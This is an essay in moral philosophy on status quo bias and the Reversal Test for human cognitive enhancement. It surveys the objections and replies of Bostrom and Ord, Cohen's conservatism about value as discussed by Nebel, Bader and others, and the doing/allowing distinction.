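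In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends status quo bias itself. People can rarely foresee all the effects of a change, so a reluctance to depart from what has worked may have helped our ancestors survive. Janhonen concludes that being unable to explain a preference for the status quo is not conclusive evidence of a mistake, and that it isn't obvious who should bear the burden of proof. Bostrom and Ord can accept the point about evidence, since they claim only that this inability is a reason for suspicion.

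A long-standing practice can be wise for reasons that nobody remembers, but people's preference for the status quo doesn't seem to depend on how old it is. The students who refused to exchange their mugs had owned them for only a few minutes. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people choosing between hypothetical investments became much more likely to choose one when told that a significant part of their inheritance was already in it. A preference that is as strong for new arrangements as for old ones is poor evidence that a particular arrangement has proved itself over time. Evidence that a practice has survived many different conditions would be better, and would directly answer the Reversal Test.

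In *Die Befangenheit zugunsten des Status quo in der Bioethik*, an essay on opposition to genetically modified crops in Germany, Beckstein (2014) concludes that a comparison of conventional and new farming methods should include the unknown effects of both. Conventional methods may have useful effects that nobody has noticed, but new methods may also have unknown effects, good or bad.

### Transition costs

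A change can be a mistake even if the new state would be better than the old one. Bostrom and Ord's example is the metric system. Few people doubt that it is superior, but switching might cost the United States more than the improvement is worth. Someone who opposes a change for this reason doesn't have to claim that the present level is a local optimum.

Average height is a similar case. Suppose an intervention would make everybody four inches taller. Clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of roughly the present heights, and there would be no obvious benefit if everybody grew. It could be reasonable to oppose both an increase and a decrease. (Bostrom and Ord add that the actual rise in average height is welcome, because it comes with better nutrition.)

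Raising intelligence would have transition costs too. Schools might need new curricula, some games would become too easy, and enhanced children might not get on so well with ordinary parents. Bostrom and Ord reply that these costs would arise once, while the benefits would be permanent. For example, a benefit of 3 a year would match a single cost of 60 after 20 years. They also point out that schools often rewrite curricula for trivial reasons, and that clever children already grow up with less clever parents. But they admit that weighing these costs and benefits takes intuition, which status quo bias could influence. They designed the Double Reversal Test partly to deal with that problem.

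### Risk

Someone can reasonably oppose changes in both directions without believing that the present level is best. Suppose they know that a change in one direction would be an improvement but have no idea which. Each change has an even chance of producing a gain of 2 or a loss of 3, so its expected value is −0.5. They should refuse both changes even though they are certain that one of them would help.

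Bostrom and Ord discuss a similar case and agree that leaving things alone may be prudent if the possible losses are large and the possible gains small. But uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo. If the possible gain were 3 and the possible loss 2, a change in either direction would be worth trying.

Bostrom and Ord think that uncertainty about the effects of greater intelligence is a reason in favour of increasing it. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen science, literature or humour, and Bostrom and Ord suggest that we may be equally unable to imagine what greater intelligence would bring. It might also help people prevent pandemics and notice dangers that nobody yet understands, so even someone who cares only about avoiding risk has to count the risks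 it would reduce.

In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) accepts that the tribe's members would probably live longer if they became more intelligent, but he sees no good reason to think they would be happier, because people in pre-industrial societies appear to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. However, people in pre-industrial societies have modern human intelligence, so the comparison suggests that industry doesn't make people happier but doesn't show whether greater intelligence would.

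Beckstein offers a more general reason for caution. Each extra unit of satisfaction tends to be worth less than the one before, so a loss does more harm than a gain of the same size does good. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. These considerations can justify refusing an even bet but not every bet, and Bostrom and Ord think the expected gains from intelligence are very large.

In *Neoliberalising Bioethics*, a reply to Bostrom and Ord, Birch (2008) objects that they treat loss aversion as a mistake even though losses really do affect people more than gains. Bostrom and Ord had allowed that emotional reactions can be among the consequences of a change. They worried that someone evaluating the change may misjudge the strength of those reactions, and they cite evidence that people overestimate how long their feelings about future events will last.

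### Person-affecting ethics

Some consequentialists hold that we should benefit only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this person-affecting view, the prospect of an excellent life is not in itself a reason to create a new person. We may also have no reason to turn ourselves into radically different people, even if those people would have better lives.

Bostrom and Ord reply that almost everyone, including people who hold this view, would think it is a bad idea to select embryos with disorders that cause severe cognitive impairment. Whatever explains this judgement may also be a reason to select for greater intelligence. Existing people might prefer to have intelligent children, for example, or might benefit in old age from cures that a more capable generation discovers.

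The case is more direct for people who are already alive. Nobody would want to become slightly less intelligent, for example by eating lead paint. Bostrom and Ord argue that if a small loss of intelligence would be bad for us, a small gain should be good for us, unless we already have the ideal amount. They concede that a very large gain might turn someone into a different person, but compare it with growing up, which involves profound psychological changes that nobody regrets on a child's behalf. The comparison is less reassuring for adults, who have projects and relationships that a drastic change might end.

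### The poisoned water supply

The Double Reversal Test is meant for people who oppose both an increase and a decrease. Bostrom and Ord explain it with a story in which a poison gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. The poison causes mild brain damage, but scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence enough to offset the damage. Many years later, the poison is about to disappear.

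The story contains no figures, but suppose for illustration that average ability starts at 100, the poison lowers it by 10, and the therapy raises it by 10.

| Stage | Average ability |
|---|---|
| Clean water, no therapy | 100 |
| Poisoned water, no therapy | 90 |
| Poisoned water, with therapy | 100 |
| Clean water again, after therapy | 110 |

Bostrom and Ord first ask whether people should take the therapy when the poison arrives, and expect everyone to say yes. They then ask whether, once the poison disappears, people should do something to stay at 100, such as putting more poison in the water or having minor brain surgery. They think this would be absurd. But if nobody acts, ability will rise to 110, the same result as if people whose water was never poisoned had taken the therapy. They conclude that giving it to those people would be good too.

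The status quo and the default usually coincide, but just before the poison disappears, the status quo is an ability of 100 and the default is 110. A person who cared only about keeping ability at its present level would want to prevent the rise, and one who always preferred the default would have refused the therapy. Most people would accept the therapy and then allow the rise. If they also oppose enhancement when the water is clean, they favour 110 over 100 in one case and 100 over 110 in the other, and both times they favour the outcome that requires no action. Philosophical Disquisitions describes this as switching between two conceptions of the status quo, and takes the switch as a sign that the attachment to current levels is unprincipled.

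Average height passes this test as well. If something threatened to make everyone shorter, there might be reason to prevent this with growth hormone. If the threat went away, there might be reason to stop the hormone so that people didn't become taller than before. Someone who gives these answers favours the present height in both cases.

### Keeping a change and starting one

The inference from the poisoned-water story has a gap. Let *b* be the benefit of an ability of 110 instead of 100, *c* the cost to society of adapting to it, *i* the cost of giving the therapy, and *r* the cost of undoing its effect after the poison has gone.

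When the poison disappears, doing nothing is worth *b* − *c*. Undoing the therapy's effect costs *r* and leaves everyone at 100, so it is worth −*r*. If people are right not to undo it, then *b* − *c* > −*r*. If the water was never poisoned, the therapy is worthwhile only if *b* − *c* > *i*. This condition is stricter, so a therapy can be worth keeping but not worth starting. The figures in the table are invented for illustration.

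| *b* | *c* | *i* | *r* | Leave ability at 110 | Undo the effect | Give therapy in clean water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 15 | −4 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |

In all three rows, people are right to leave ability at 110. In the top row, the therapy is also worth giving when the water is clean, as Bostrom and Ord conclude. In the middle row, the higher ability is slightly better, but not by enough to justify the burden of the therapy. In the bottom row, the therapy is no burden to provide but still does more harm than good, and people accept an ability of 110 only because returning to 100 would be even worse.

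Bostrom and Ord say that a judgement against undoing the effect already takes account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics. It does take account of the cost of adapting to a more intelligent population. But it omits the cost of intervening, *i*, and includes a cost of undoing the effect, *r*, that doesn't arise where the water was clean all along. They could reply that the therapy in their story is cheap, so *i* is close to zero. They can't say the same about *r*, because their examples of undoing the effect are poisoning the water and operating on people's brains. These methods are part of why undoing the effect seems absurd. In the height example, by contrast, people can just stop taking a hormone.

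A fairer version would let people stay at 100 safely and for free. Many would probably still choose 110. Their choice would show that *b* is greater than *c*, so the argument for enhancement would work, at least if the therapy is also cheap.

The benefit and the cost of adapting might also differ between the two worlds. Bostrom and Ord consider whether people in the poisoned world would have become used to the idea of therapy, but doubt that this would matter much. Recovery from the poison would also be gradual, and society might adapt more easily to a slow rise than to a sudden one. The therapy would have been in use for years by the time the poison disappeared, so doctors would know more about its side effects. They would still not know how society works at 110, because ability would have stayed at 100.

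Someone might also object that enhancing people directly would set a dangerous precedent, whereas compensating for a poison would not. Bostrom and Ord reply by imagining a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and then recovery, until average ability is far higher than today. They challenge the objector to name a stage at which people should have refused the therapy or prevented the recovery. This reply works against someone who objects to high intelligence as such. But it has the same gap as the original story, because at each stage the rise happens unless somebody acts to prevent it.

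Clarke calls the Double Reversal Test rather complicated and had found no published work in which a philosopher applied it, but Beckstein had adapted it to farming two years earlier. In his version, scientists predict seven years of drought, and farmers switch to genetically modified maize that can withstand it. The harvest survives, and the climate then returns to normal. Beckstein argues that people who would keep the modified maize should support it now, without any drought, because the two situations are qualitatively the same. But they differ in ways that matter in the algebra, because after the drought farmers would already have paid for the switch and would have seven years of evidence about the crop.

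Beckstein also thinks it would be inconsistent to oppose modified maize today and return to conventional maize after the drought, since this would mean preferring the status quo now and a former state of affairs then. This is a mistake, because such a person prefers conventional maize both times, just as someone may prefer the present average height throughout.

Christian Weidemann has criticised the Double Reversal Test for confusing the issue, since for many enhancements the practical question may be whether the benefits outweigh the transition costs. The algebra partly supports him, because a scenario in which someone has already borne some of those costs does not reliably show whether they are worth bearing.

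### Objections to the burden of proof

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objects to asking the critics for a justification. People who want action on global warming have to provide evidence that the threat is real, but Bostrom and Ord, he complains, demand a justification from people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future. He compares this with creationists who demand absolute proof of evolution and, when they don't get it, present their own doctrine as another unproven theory. Clarke replies that the comparison fails because creationists ignore overwhelming evidence to escape a burden that science places on them. There seems to be no comparable evidence against enhancement for Bostrom and Ord to ignore.

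Nordmann's complaint about speculation is stronger, but it is compatible with the Reversal Test. The test applies to people who judge that a change would have bad consequences overall. Someone who says that nobody knows enough to judge has not made that claim, so the test does not apply to them. It would also be reasonable to ignore the proposal until there is evidence that the technology is possible.

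Nordmann also accuses Bostrom and Ord of offering a false choice between endorsing enhancement and believing that human nature is already optimal. This isn't quite fair, since they accept that transition costs and risk can be reasons to reject a change even if the present level isn't best. But Nordmann also thinks it is a mistake to treat a human being as a collection of separate quantities to be optimised one at a time. This objection is serious when the quantities affect one another. A change in intelligence might be good or bad depending on how patient or kind people are, so there may be no useful answer about intelligence alone.

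Clarke accepts that the test can be useful, but thinks it applies in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they missed a way of meeting the burden. Birch raises the related problem that the test works only for quantities that vary continuously. For example, it does not clearly apply to the choice between two town plans, because neither plan is the opposite of the other.

Birch adds that an increase and a decrease may be bad for different reasons. Enhancement might threaten equality, for instance, while deliberately reducing people's abilities would threaten justice. In *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement* (2021), a master's thesis responding to the Reversal Test, Monro similarly tries to meet the burden by appealing to injustice. Monro argues that the best-off would probably get most of the enhancements, and that this would seriously wrong people who couldn't afford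 them, but doesn't deny that greater intelligence could benefit the person who has it.

Bostrom and Ord had anticipated the point about inequality. If it would be bad to enhance the wealthy, they ask, would it be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage? Suppose that enhancing the wealthy would do 5 units of good and 7 units of harm through inequality. If the effects are symmetrical, reducing their intelligence by the same amount would remove 5 units of good and 7 of harm, a net improvement. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why the effects aren't symmetrical.

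There are at least two possible answers. One is that it is wrong to damage people's brains whatever the consequences, but that is a moral constraint on action, not a claim about which outcome is better. The other is that the harm from inequality grows faster than the gap between rich and poor. If widening the gap would do 7 units of harm but narrowing it by the same amount would prevent only 4, the two changes could both be bad overall. This answer would meet the burden if someone could show that the present gap is near the point where the costs and benefits balance. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had access to education.

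They concede that the test is less useful on questions of equality when the person has average welfare. Raising or lowering that person's intelligence would create inequality, so the status quo is already a local optimum for equality.

### Consequences only

Both tests concern only consequences, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the acting/allowing distinction might separate the two halves of the poisoned-water story. Someone who thinks it is wrong to alter human genes, whatever the results, can agree with everything they say about results. (Others dispute the account of value itself, as Cohen and Nebel do when they argue that there can be reason to preserve a valuable thing because it already exists.)

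The tests can still apply to part of an argument that isn't wholly about consequences. Some critics say that genetic engineering would give parents too much control over future generations. Parents already influence what their children will be like by choosing a partner, deciding when to have children and raising them. Bostrom and Ord ask whether less influence would be good if more would be bad. A critic who answers no has to explain why parents currently have the right amount.

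### Swapping the status quo and the change

The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, describes a simpler check for status quo bias, which is to imagine that the alternative is already in place and that the present state of affairs is the proposed change. A person thinking of moving to a new city can imagine already living there and consider whether they would move to the city where they actually live. An investor reluctant to sell an asset can consider whether they would buy it if they didn't own it. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each proposed a similar reversal of Robert Nozick's "experience machine" thought experiment, in which a person decides whether to plug into a machine that provides pleasant experiences.

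This method doesn't need a quantity that can go up or down, so it works for cities and town plans as well as for speed limits. It is also easier to use than the Double Reversal Test but has the same difficulty with costs. A person who wouldn't move in either direction may think the difference between the cities isn't worth the cost of moving. They might also have friends in whichever city they imagine living in. The investor's answer is better evidence of bias if buying and selling cost almost nothing, since there is then little other reason to keep an asset they wouldn't buy.

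## The view that existing valuable things should be preserved

People usually pass the Reversal Test by showing that the present state is better than the alternatives or that changing it would be too difficult or harmful. Conservatism about value, which the political philosopher G. A. Cohen set out in *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), allows another answer, because it can favour keeping a valuable thing even when a better one could replace it. Cohen was a socialist, and by "conservatism" he didn't mean the politics of conservative parties.

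### Cherishing a particular thing

Cohen argued against people who treat valuable things as containers for value. Someone who cares about a painting only for its beauty should destroy it if that would let them make a slightly more beautiful one, because they would end up with more of what they care about. Classical utilitarians are the best-known supporters of this kind of view.

Cohen contrasted cherishing a thing with caring only about the amount of value. A person can decide to value a painting until something better comes along, but can't decide to cherish it on those terms. Anyone who would happily give up a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso doesn't cherish the Tintoretto. Cohen argued that whatever has value in itself deserves cherishing, and that people who cherish a thing have reason to regret its destruction even if a replacement makes up the lost value. People who care only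 about the amount of value have no such reason. He concluded that we are right to be biased towards existing valuable things.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that everything valuable in itself deserves cherishing. A utilitarian could say that cherishing what they love is good for people, but that a painting nobody loves gives us no reason to turn down a better one.

Bader (2013) reviews *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a collection that includes the essay, and finds three ideas behind Cohen's bias. The main one is particular value, the value a thing has as the particular valuable thing it is. Cohen's example was his own Oxford college, All Souls. He opposed changes that would help it promote research but destroy its identity, though he accepted that it could change in some ways without losing that identity.

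A thing has personal value because of its relation to someone. Cohen, for example, was attached to a pencil eraser that he didn't think was especially valuable.

He also thought that we must accept some things as given. He imagined a man who gradually replaces defective bits of his flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called this "a ghastly scenario". He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all our bad traits, such as envy, partly because those traits are part of what makes human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

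*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates particular value with a story about Michelangelo. Suppose he carved *David* from a unique material, and later realised that he could have used it for an even more beautiful statue of Eve. He can still destroy *David* and reuse the material, and everybody agrees that *Eve* would be better. On Cohen's view, he should leave *David* alone. The reason to preserve *David* isn't absolute, so a good enough replacement could justify destroying it, but people should still regret the loss.

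### From keeping things to preferring the status quo

In his 2015 article, Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and wealth, then gives Job ten new children and twice as many animals as before. Nebel thinks Job still had reason to prefer that his first family had survived, and to regret its replacement.

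The story shows that people don't treat children as interchangeable, but Cohen's principle is only one possible explanation. Others are that dying was bad for the first children and that Job was their father. Nebel concedes that examples of love are closer to personal value than to particular value. He uses them as an analogy, to suggest that the right attitude to valuable things in general resembles love in not treating its objects as interchangeable.

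For Nebel, the reason to prefer an existing valuable thing is that it exists and a change would destroy it, not that it is the status quo. But this reason still depends on the status quo, because we can't have a reason to preserve something that never existed. If Michelangelo had carved *Eve* first, there would be a reason to keep *Eve*. A conservative's preference therefore varies with what exists, as in status quo bias, but it responds to a genuine reason each time. Nebel adds that if we have reason to preserve something, we plausibly also have reason to prefer outcomes in which we preserve it.

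The view that existing valuable things should be preserved gives people another way to pass the Reversal Test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage existing ways of life, or a culture's understanding of itself. Bostrom and Ord had argued that the present level is unlikely to be a peak, because most possible levels aren't peaks. But a conservative's reason to keep what exists applies whatever the present level is. Suppose that a rise in intelligence would do 2 units of good but 3 units of harm by damaging something worth keeping, while a fall would be bad in itself and would also damage something worth keeping. A conservative can oppose both changes without believing that humanity happened to start at the best level. If the rise would do 20 units of good, the conservative should support it. For this reason Nebel describes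 conservatism as only a "partial rescue" of the person taking the test.

This defence of the status quo works better against large changes than small ones. Pugh and colleagues point out that All Souls has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its identity, and that a new quad in the existing style might not threaten it either, but a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would. They call changes that respect existing value "organic". Average IQ scores have risen for several generations, and hardly anyone thinks this destroyed something precious. Another small rise would probably be harmless too, so a conservative would have little reason to oppose it. A sudden and drastic rise might be different, but the Reversal Test was already weaker for large changes.

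### Theories that derive reasons from desires

Many economists call status quo bias irrational while taking a subjective view of preferences, and Nebel argues that they can't plausibly do both. He borrows the distinction between subjective and objective theories from the philosopher Derek Parfit. On objective theories, features of an outcome give us reasons to prefer it. On subjective theories, we have reasons for a preference only when having it would help to satisfy some other preference.

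Subjectivists usually allow some criticism of preferences. They may, for example, count only the preferences we would have if we were fully informed and thinking clearly. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even where people didn't seem to lack relevant information about the alternatives. Subjectivists could stipulate that ideally rational people would ignore which option is the status quo, but Nebel replies that this assumes the conclusion. It would be like telling someone that their wish for coffee is irrational because ideally rational people, by definition, don't drink coffee.

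Subjectivists can also object to arbitrary preferences. In Parfit's example of Future Tuesday Indifference, a man wants to avoid pain on every day except future Tuesdays. He would choose several hours of agony next Tuesday over five minutes of slight pain on any other day, although he knows what pain is like and has no false beliefs about Tuesdays. This seems irrational. A subjectivist might say that he is drawing an arbitrary distinction, but can't say that he is ignoring the badness of pain.

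Nebel asks what "arbitrary" could mean here. Parfit calls a preference arbitrary if no facts about the options count in its favour, but subjectivists can't use this definition, because they deny that such facts give us reasons. They might instead call a preference arbitrary if it relies on an artificial category. The standard example is "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before some date, or blue and observed after it. Wanting to collect grue emeralds would be arbitrary in this sense, and perhaps so would caring about which pains fall on a Tuesday.

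Nebel replies that artificial categories can't fully explain why some aims seem arbitrary. He imagines a character called Negative Nancy, whose greatest aim is to count negatively charged particles, though she doesn't find this soothing or pleasant. Her aim seems arbitrary even though negative charge is about as natural a category as there is. Artificial categories might still be one source of arbitrariness, but "what exists now" isn't especially artificial. It depends on when someone is thinking, much as "me" depends on who is thinking, and it isn't irrational to prefer something because it is better for me.

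Finally, a subjectivist might say that a preference for the status quo is arbitrary when the status quo came about arbitrarily. Nebel tests this with the Traffic Genie, which offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right. The genie will reverse the road signs and give drivers vivid memories of driving on the right. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left. If the legislators who chose the left might as well have flipped a coin, the subjectivist can say that this is why today's preference is arbitrary.

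Nebel replies that the motive for the original choice doesn't settle whether the preference is rational today. If left-handed people had chosen the left out of a superstition that nobody now believes, their motive would not make Parliament any more rational in preferring the left today. Parliament could also have a good reason today even if the original legislators had none. The preference seems arbitrary because driving on the left has no feature that makes it worth preferring for its own sake, an explanation that only an objectivist can give.

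The argument doesn't show that status quo bias is rational. A subjectivist could avoid the problem by accepting that no preference is irrational in itself, including Nancy's. Subjectivists can still criticise people whose attachment to the status quo frustrates their own goals. Someone who wants a comfortable retirement but stays in a poor pension plan only because it is their current one is making a mistake by their own standards. Some critics object that preferences which switch with the status quo are incoherent, which is a different complaint from arbitrariness.

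### Which things are worth keeping

Cohen's principle explains the Traffic Genie easily. Driving on the left is useful because everyone in Britain does it, but it isn't valuable for its own sake, so once the genie removes the drawbacks of switching, there is nothing to preserve.

Nebel also discusses Coca-Cola's decision in 1985 to replace its original drink with New Coke, which had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers didn't dislike the new taste, but they objected to losing the old formula, which the company later brought back as Coca-Cola Classic. Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle justifies their reaction, because the original Coke isn't valuable for its own sake. He allows that some people might see it as part of their culture, and mentions Michael Otsuka's suggestion that it had personal value for them.

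If Nebel is right about Coke, his defence doesn't cover many of the best-documented examples of status quo bias. People favour whichever car colour, investment or insurance policy an experimenter or a state has presented as the existing one, though nobody cherishes an insurance policy. Nebel thinks Cohen's principle lets many cases of status quo bias pass the Reversal Test, but he says he isn't defending the bias in all or most cases.

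Pugh and colleagues think that Cohen's best examples are really about history. They change the Michelangelo story so that he carves *Eve* from leftover material without touching *David*, then immediately thinks of an even better statue that would require destroying *Eve*. They find the case for destroying *Eve* much stronger than the case for destroying *David*, partly because *David* has a long history that people care about. Cohen denied that a valuable thing gains particular value by lasting longer, so he would give the new *Eve* the same kind of protection.

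If history is what matters, conservatism is a poor defence of status quo bias, since people also cling to things they have had for only a few minutes. Conservatism might not even conflict with utilitarian thinking. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, argues that consequentialists can explain many cases like Cohen's by accepting that historical significance can make things valuable for their own sake. Shelly Kagan, for example, thinks that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation has such value because of its role in history. If so, *David* may be more valuable than the beautiful *Eve* that would replace it, and someone who wants as much value as possible should keep it. A conservative in Cohen's sense has to say that we should keep *David* even if *Eve* is more valuable after we count *David*'s history, at least if the difference is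 slight.

### How strong the reason is

Cohen never said how much extra value a replacement needs. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes an earlier version of the essay in which Cohen warned readers that he wouldn't say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths.

Bader shows that problems arise however large the bias is. Suppose an existing statue is worth 10 and the bias adds 3, so that only a replacement worth more than 13 would justify destroying it. The sculptor could replace it with a statue worth 12 or one worth 14, and so should choose the one worth 14. If the sculptor wrongly chooses the one worth 12, that statue now exists and the bias adds 3 to its value too, which brings it to 15. It would then be wrong to correct the mistake by replacing it with the one worth 14.

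Regret changes in a similar way. Before the wrong choice, people should see it as losing 13 to gain 12. Afterwards, they have something worth 15 in place of something that was worth 13, so it seems they should be glad. Pugh and colleagues see no inconsistency in this change, because they read the reasons as relative to a time. That answers the charge of contradiction, but it is still odd that people should dread an event they ought to welcome once it has happened.

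Bader concludes that assigning extra value to existing things is the wrong way to explain why they aren't replaceable. He thinks a more promising explanation is that they have a status we should respect, as people do. We refuse to kill one person to create a happier one out of respect for the person who exists, not because existing gives that person extra value.

### Unjust arrangements

A principle that favours what exists could easily protect privilege. Cohen answered that justice always trumps the conservative bias. Nebel says that injustice and harm are bad, so the principle gives us no reason to preserve them. But good and bad things often come together, as slavery and the pyramids did in Cohen's example of ancient Egypt. Nebel thinks that ending an injustice usually matters more than preserving valuable things, but that people who do the right thing may still have reason to regret what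 they destroy.

The principle can still slow reform. A landowner might pay for beautiful gardens by charging tenants unfair rents. A conservative has no reason to defend the rents but has a reason to preserve the gardens, which counts against lowering the rents if the gardens would be lost. Cohen would give justice priority, while Nebel would weigh justice against preservation and usually reach the same result. Nebel also warns that people may give the conservative reason too much weight and use it to rationalise a preference for the status quo.

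Bader asks whether existing bad things should count for more, as existing good things do. If we should cherish what is good, it seems we should be repelled by what is bad. Suppose an existing evil has a value of −10 but counts as −12 because it exists. Replacing it with a new evil worth −11 would look like an improvement. Once the new evil exists, it counts as −13, so replacing it with one worth −12 also looks like an improvement. Repeating this would end in misery, even though each step looked like an improvement. Conservatives can avoid this result by applying the bias only to good things, but then they need to explain why it doesn't apply to bad ones.

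Cohen's commitment to justice also limits how far his conservatism can be used to oppose enhancement. He believed that people shouldn't be worse off because of bad luck, and nobody chooses the talents they are born with. Pugh and colleagues argue that this could support genetic enhancement for people with fewer natural abilities, and that Cohen's conservative bias couldn't rule it out because he put justice first.

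They also think that many enhancements would preserve valuable things. They imagine a man, Charles, whose wife finds his pathological envy hard to live with. Therapy hasn't worked, so he takes a drug to reduce his envy. Cohen might regret the loss of envy from human nature as a whole, but Charles is trying to save his marriage, which is worth far more to him. Drugs that slow ageing could also preserve people's memories and abilities. Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view gives us reason to be wary of some radical changes to human nature but doesn't support a general objection to enhancement. In a later paper, *Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement*, they argue that opponents of enhancement could strengthen their case by also appealing to a reasonable partiality towards humanity.

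### Whether Cohen's view is itself status quo bias

Cohen knew Bostrom and Ord's article and thought it didn't apply to him. They considered only judgements about the consequences of a change, whereas he objected to treating a valuable thing as just a means of producing more value. Pugh and colleagues were not wholly persuaded. They write in a footnote that the conservative bias "seems suspiciously similar to status quo bias", and think the worry is greater for particular value than for personal value. A bride who keeps her wedding dress can point to her history with it, but on Cohen's account the only difference between *David* and the proposed *Eve* is that *David* exists.

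Nebel agrees that Cohen's conservatism is a kind of status quo bias, a term he uses without implying criticism. He also rejects Cohen's reason for setting the Reversal Test aside. Someone who doesn't judge acts only by their consequences can still think that the world is better, in one respect, when people do what they have reason to do. In Nebel's example, two strangers are drowning, and you could save both by taking a lifebuoy from your mother, who would then drown. He finds it plausible that the outcome is better overall if you leave her the lifebuoy, even though more people die, because you have acted rightly.

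Many people who agree that it would be wrong to take the lifebuoy would still say that two deaths are a worse outcome than one. Nebel suggests a more modest version, in which the outcomes are otherwise about equally good and acting rightly breaks the tie. This is enough to support conservatism when the replacement is no better than the original, but when the replacement is better, acting rightly has to outweigh the difference. Bader's reading leads more directly to the same conclusion. If Cohen believed that existing things have extra value that we can weigh against other kinds of value, he was making a claim about which outcomes are better, and the Reversal Test applies.

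The test doesn't settle the matter, because Nebel thinks that a conservative can pass it. The dispute is about whether there is a genuine reason to preserve existing valuable things. A critic can say that we feel reluctant to destroy *David* because of status quo bias, and that Cohen has turned this feeling into a principle. A supporter can say that people have the bias partly because they are responding to a real reason. Both would expect people to want to keep *David*, so that reaction can't show which of them is right.

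In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2022), Nebel supposes that All Souls College has recently changed radically, and that Cohen could press a button to restore it. It seems a conservative should want to press it. But the new college is now the existing one, so Cohen's principle favours keeping it unless the old college was sufficiently better. Cohen accepted this implication, though he regarded it as a shortcoming.

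Wanting to restore something isn't status quo bias, because it is a preference against the status quo. Someone who wanted to keep the old All Souls and would also bring it back passes Nebel's test for being free of the bias, since they prefer the old college whether or not it is the status quo. A revised conservatism that supports restoration therefore answers Pugh and colleagues better than Cohen did, but it is a less complete defence of status quo bias.

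### Later versions of conservatism

Nebel's later paper distinguishes Cohen's "existential" conservatism from two alternatives. On Samuel Scheffler's "attitudinal" view, valuing something yourself involves being attached to it, and so being disposed to preserve it. Nebel prefers an "object-affecting" view, on which some things matter for their own sake, as people do, and we have reason to preserve them when preservation is good for them.

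Quigley (2024) explains in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* why Scheffler was dissatisfied with Cohen's argument. Scheffler described an artist, Jill, who cares about particular paintings but not about the total amount of art in the world. She still might not care much about preserving paintings, because her interest is in making new ones. Caring about valuable things, and not just about their value, therefore doesn't commit anyone to favouring those that already exist.

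Quigley also discusses the philosopher O'Brien's attempt to isolate Cohen's intuition by comparing two possible histories. In the first, a valuable thing has always existed but is destroyed at a certain moment. In the second, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Time has no beginning or end in either history, so the thing exists for equally long in both. Anyone who prefers the second seems to think that destruction is bad in itself. Quigley grants that the example works, but doubts that an intuition this abstract explains people's ordinary reluctance to part with things. Cohen had said that everyone sane is conservative to some degree, and it doesn't seem insane to be indifferent between the two histories.

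Quigley's own explanation is attachment. People become familiar with their homes, cars and favourite paintings, and losing them hurts. They stay attached to things that no longer exist, but the attachment fades gradually, which explains why someone might want to restore a college soon after its destruction but not centuries later. People can also become attached to something before it exists. If someone has spent years designing their dream house, it would be better to build them that house than a slightly superior one they had never thought about. Quigley accepts that this view isn't strictly conservative, and extends it to things with no independent value, such as Cohen's eraser.

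A critic could reply that attachment is a weakness we should try to overcome. Quigley answers with Cohen's idea of accepting the given. Someone who is always ready to replace their home, friends or spouse with better ones is likely to be miserable, even if each exchange is an improvement. We therefore have a reason to remain somewhat attached to what we have, even if we could train ourselves out of it. But people can't get this benefit by comparing every alternative and then rejecting it to stay content, because much of the benefit comes from not making the comparisons.

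*Warrants to conserve* (2021) makes the simpler proposal that the ordinary features that make a thing valuable themselves warrant conserving it. It claims to bypass status quo bias instead of "sanitizing" it.

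## The view that doing harm is worse than allowing it

A conservative about value has reason to save *David* from a flood as well as reason not to smash it, since either event would destroy the statue. Defenders of the doing/allowing distinction think how a loss comes about also matters. If they are right, some preferences for leaving things alone follow from a moral principle and are not mistakes.

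"Worse" is an imprecise word for this view. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. It doesn't follow that an unjustified killing is worse than an unjustified letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn made a comparison with privacy. A householder's right to keep out the police is easier to override than the right to keep out other citizens, yet a police break-in without good reason is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, Smith, who drowned his cousin, and Jones, who watched his own cousin drown, could be equally bad, because neither had any justification. The distinction between doing and allowing harm matters when somebody has a strong reason to cause or permit a death, such as saving other lives.

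### Starting a threat and letting one continue

The modern debate began with Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, which compares two choices between one life and five. The driver of a runaway tram heading towards five workmen can steer it onto a track where one man is working. A judge can stop rioters from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but the judge must not frame the innocent man.

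Foot explained the difference by distinguishing negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to break a negative duty to fulfil a positive one. Foot thought that negative duties are generally stricter, even when the positive duty is strong. For example, parents may not commit murder to get food for their starving children.

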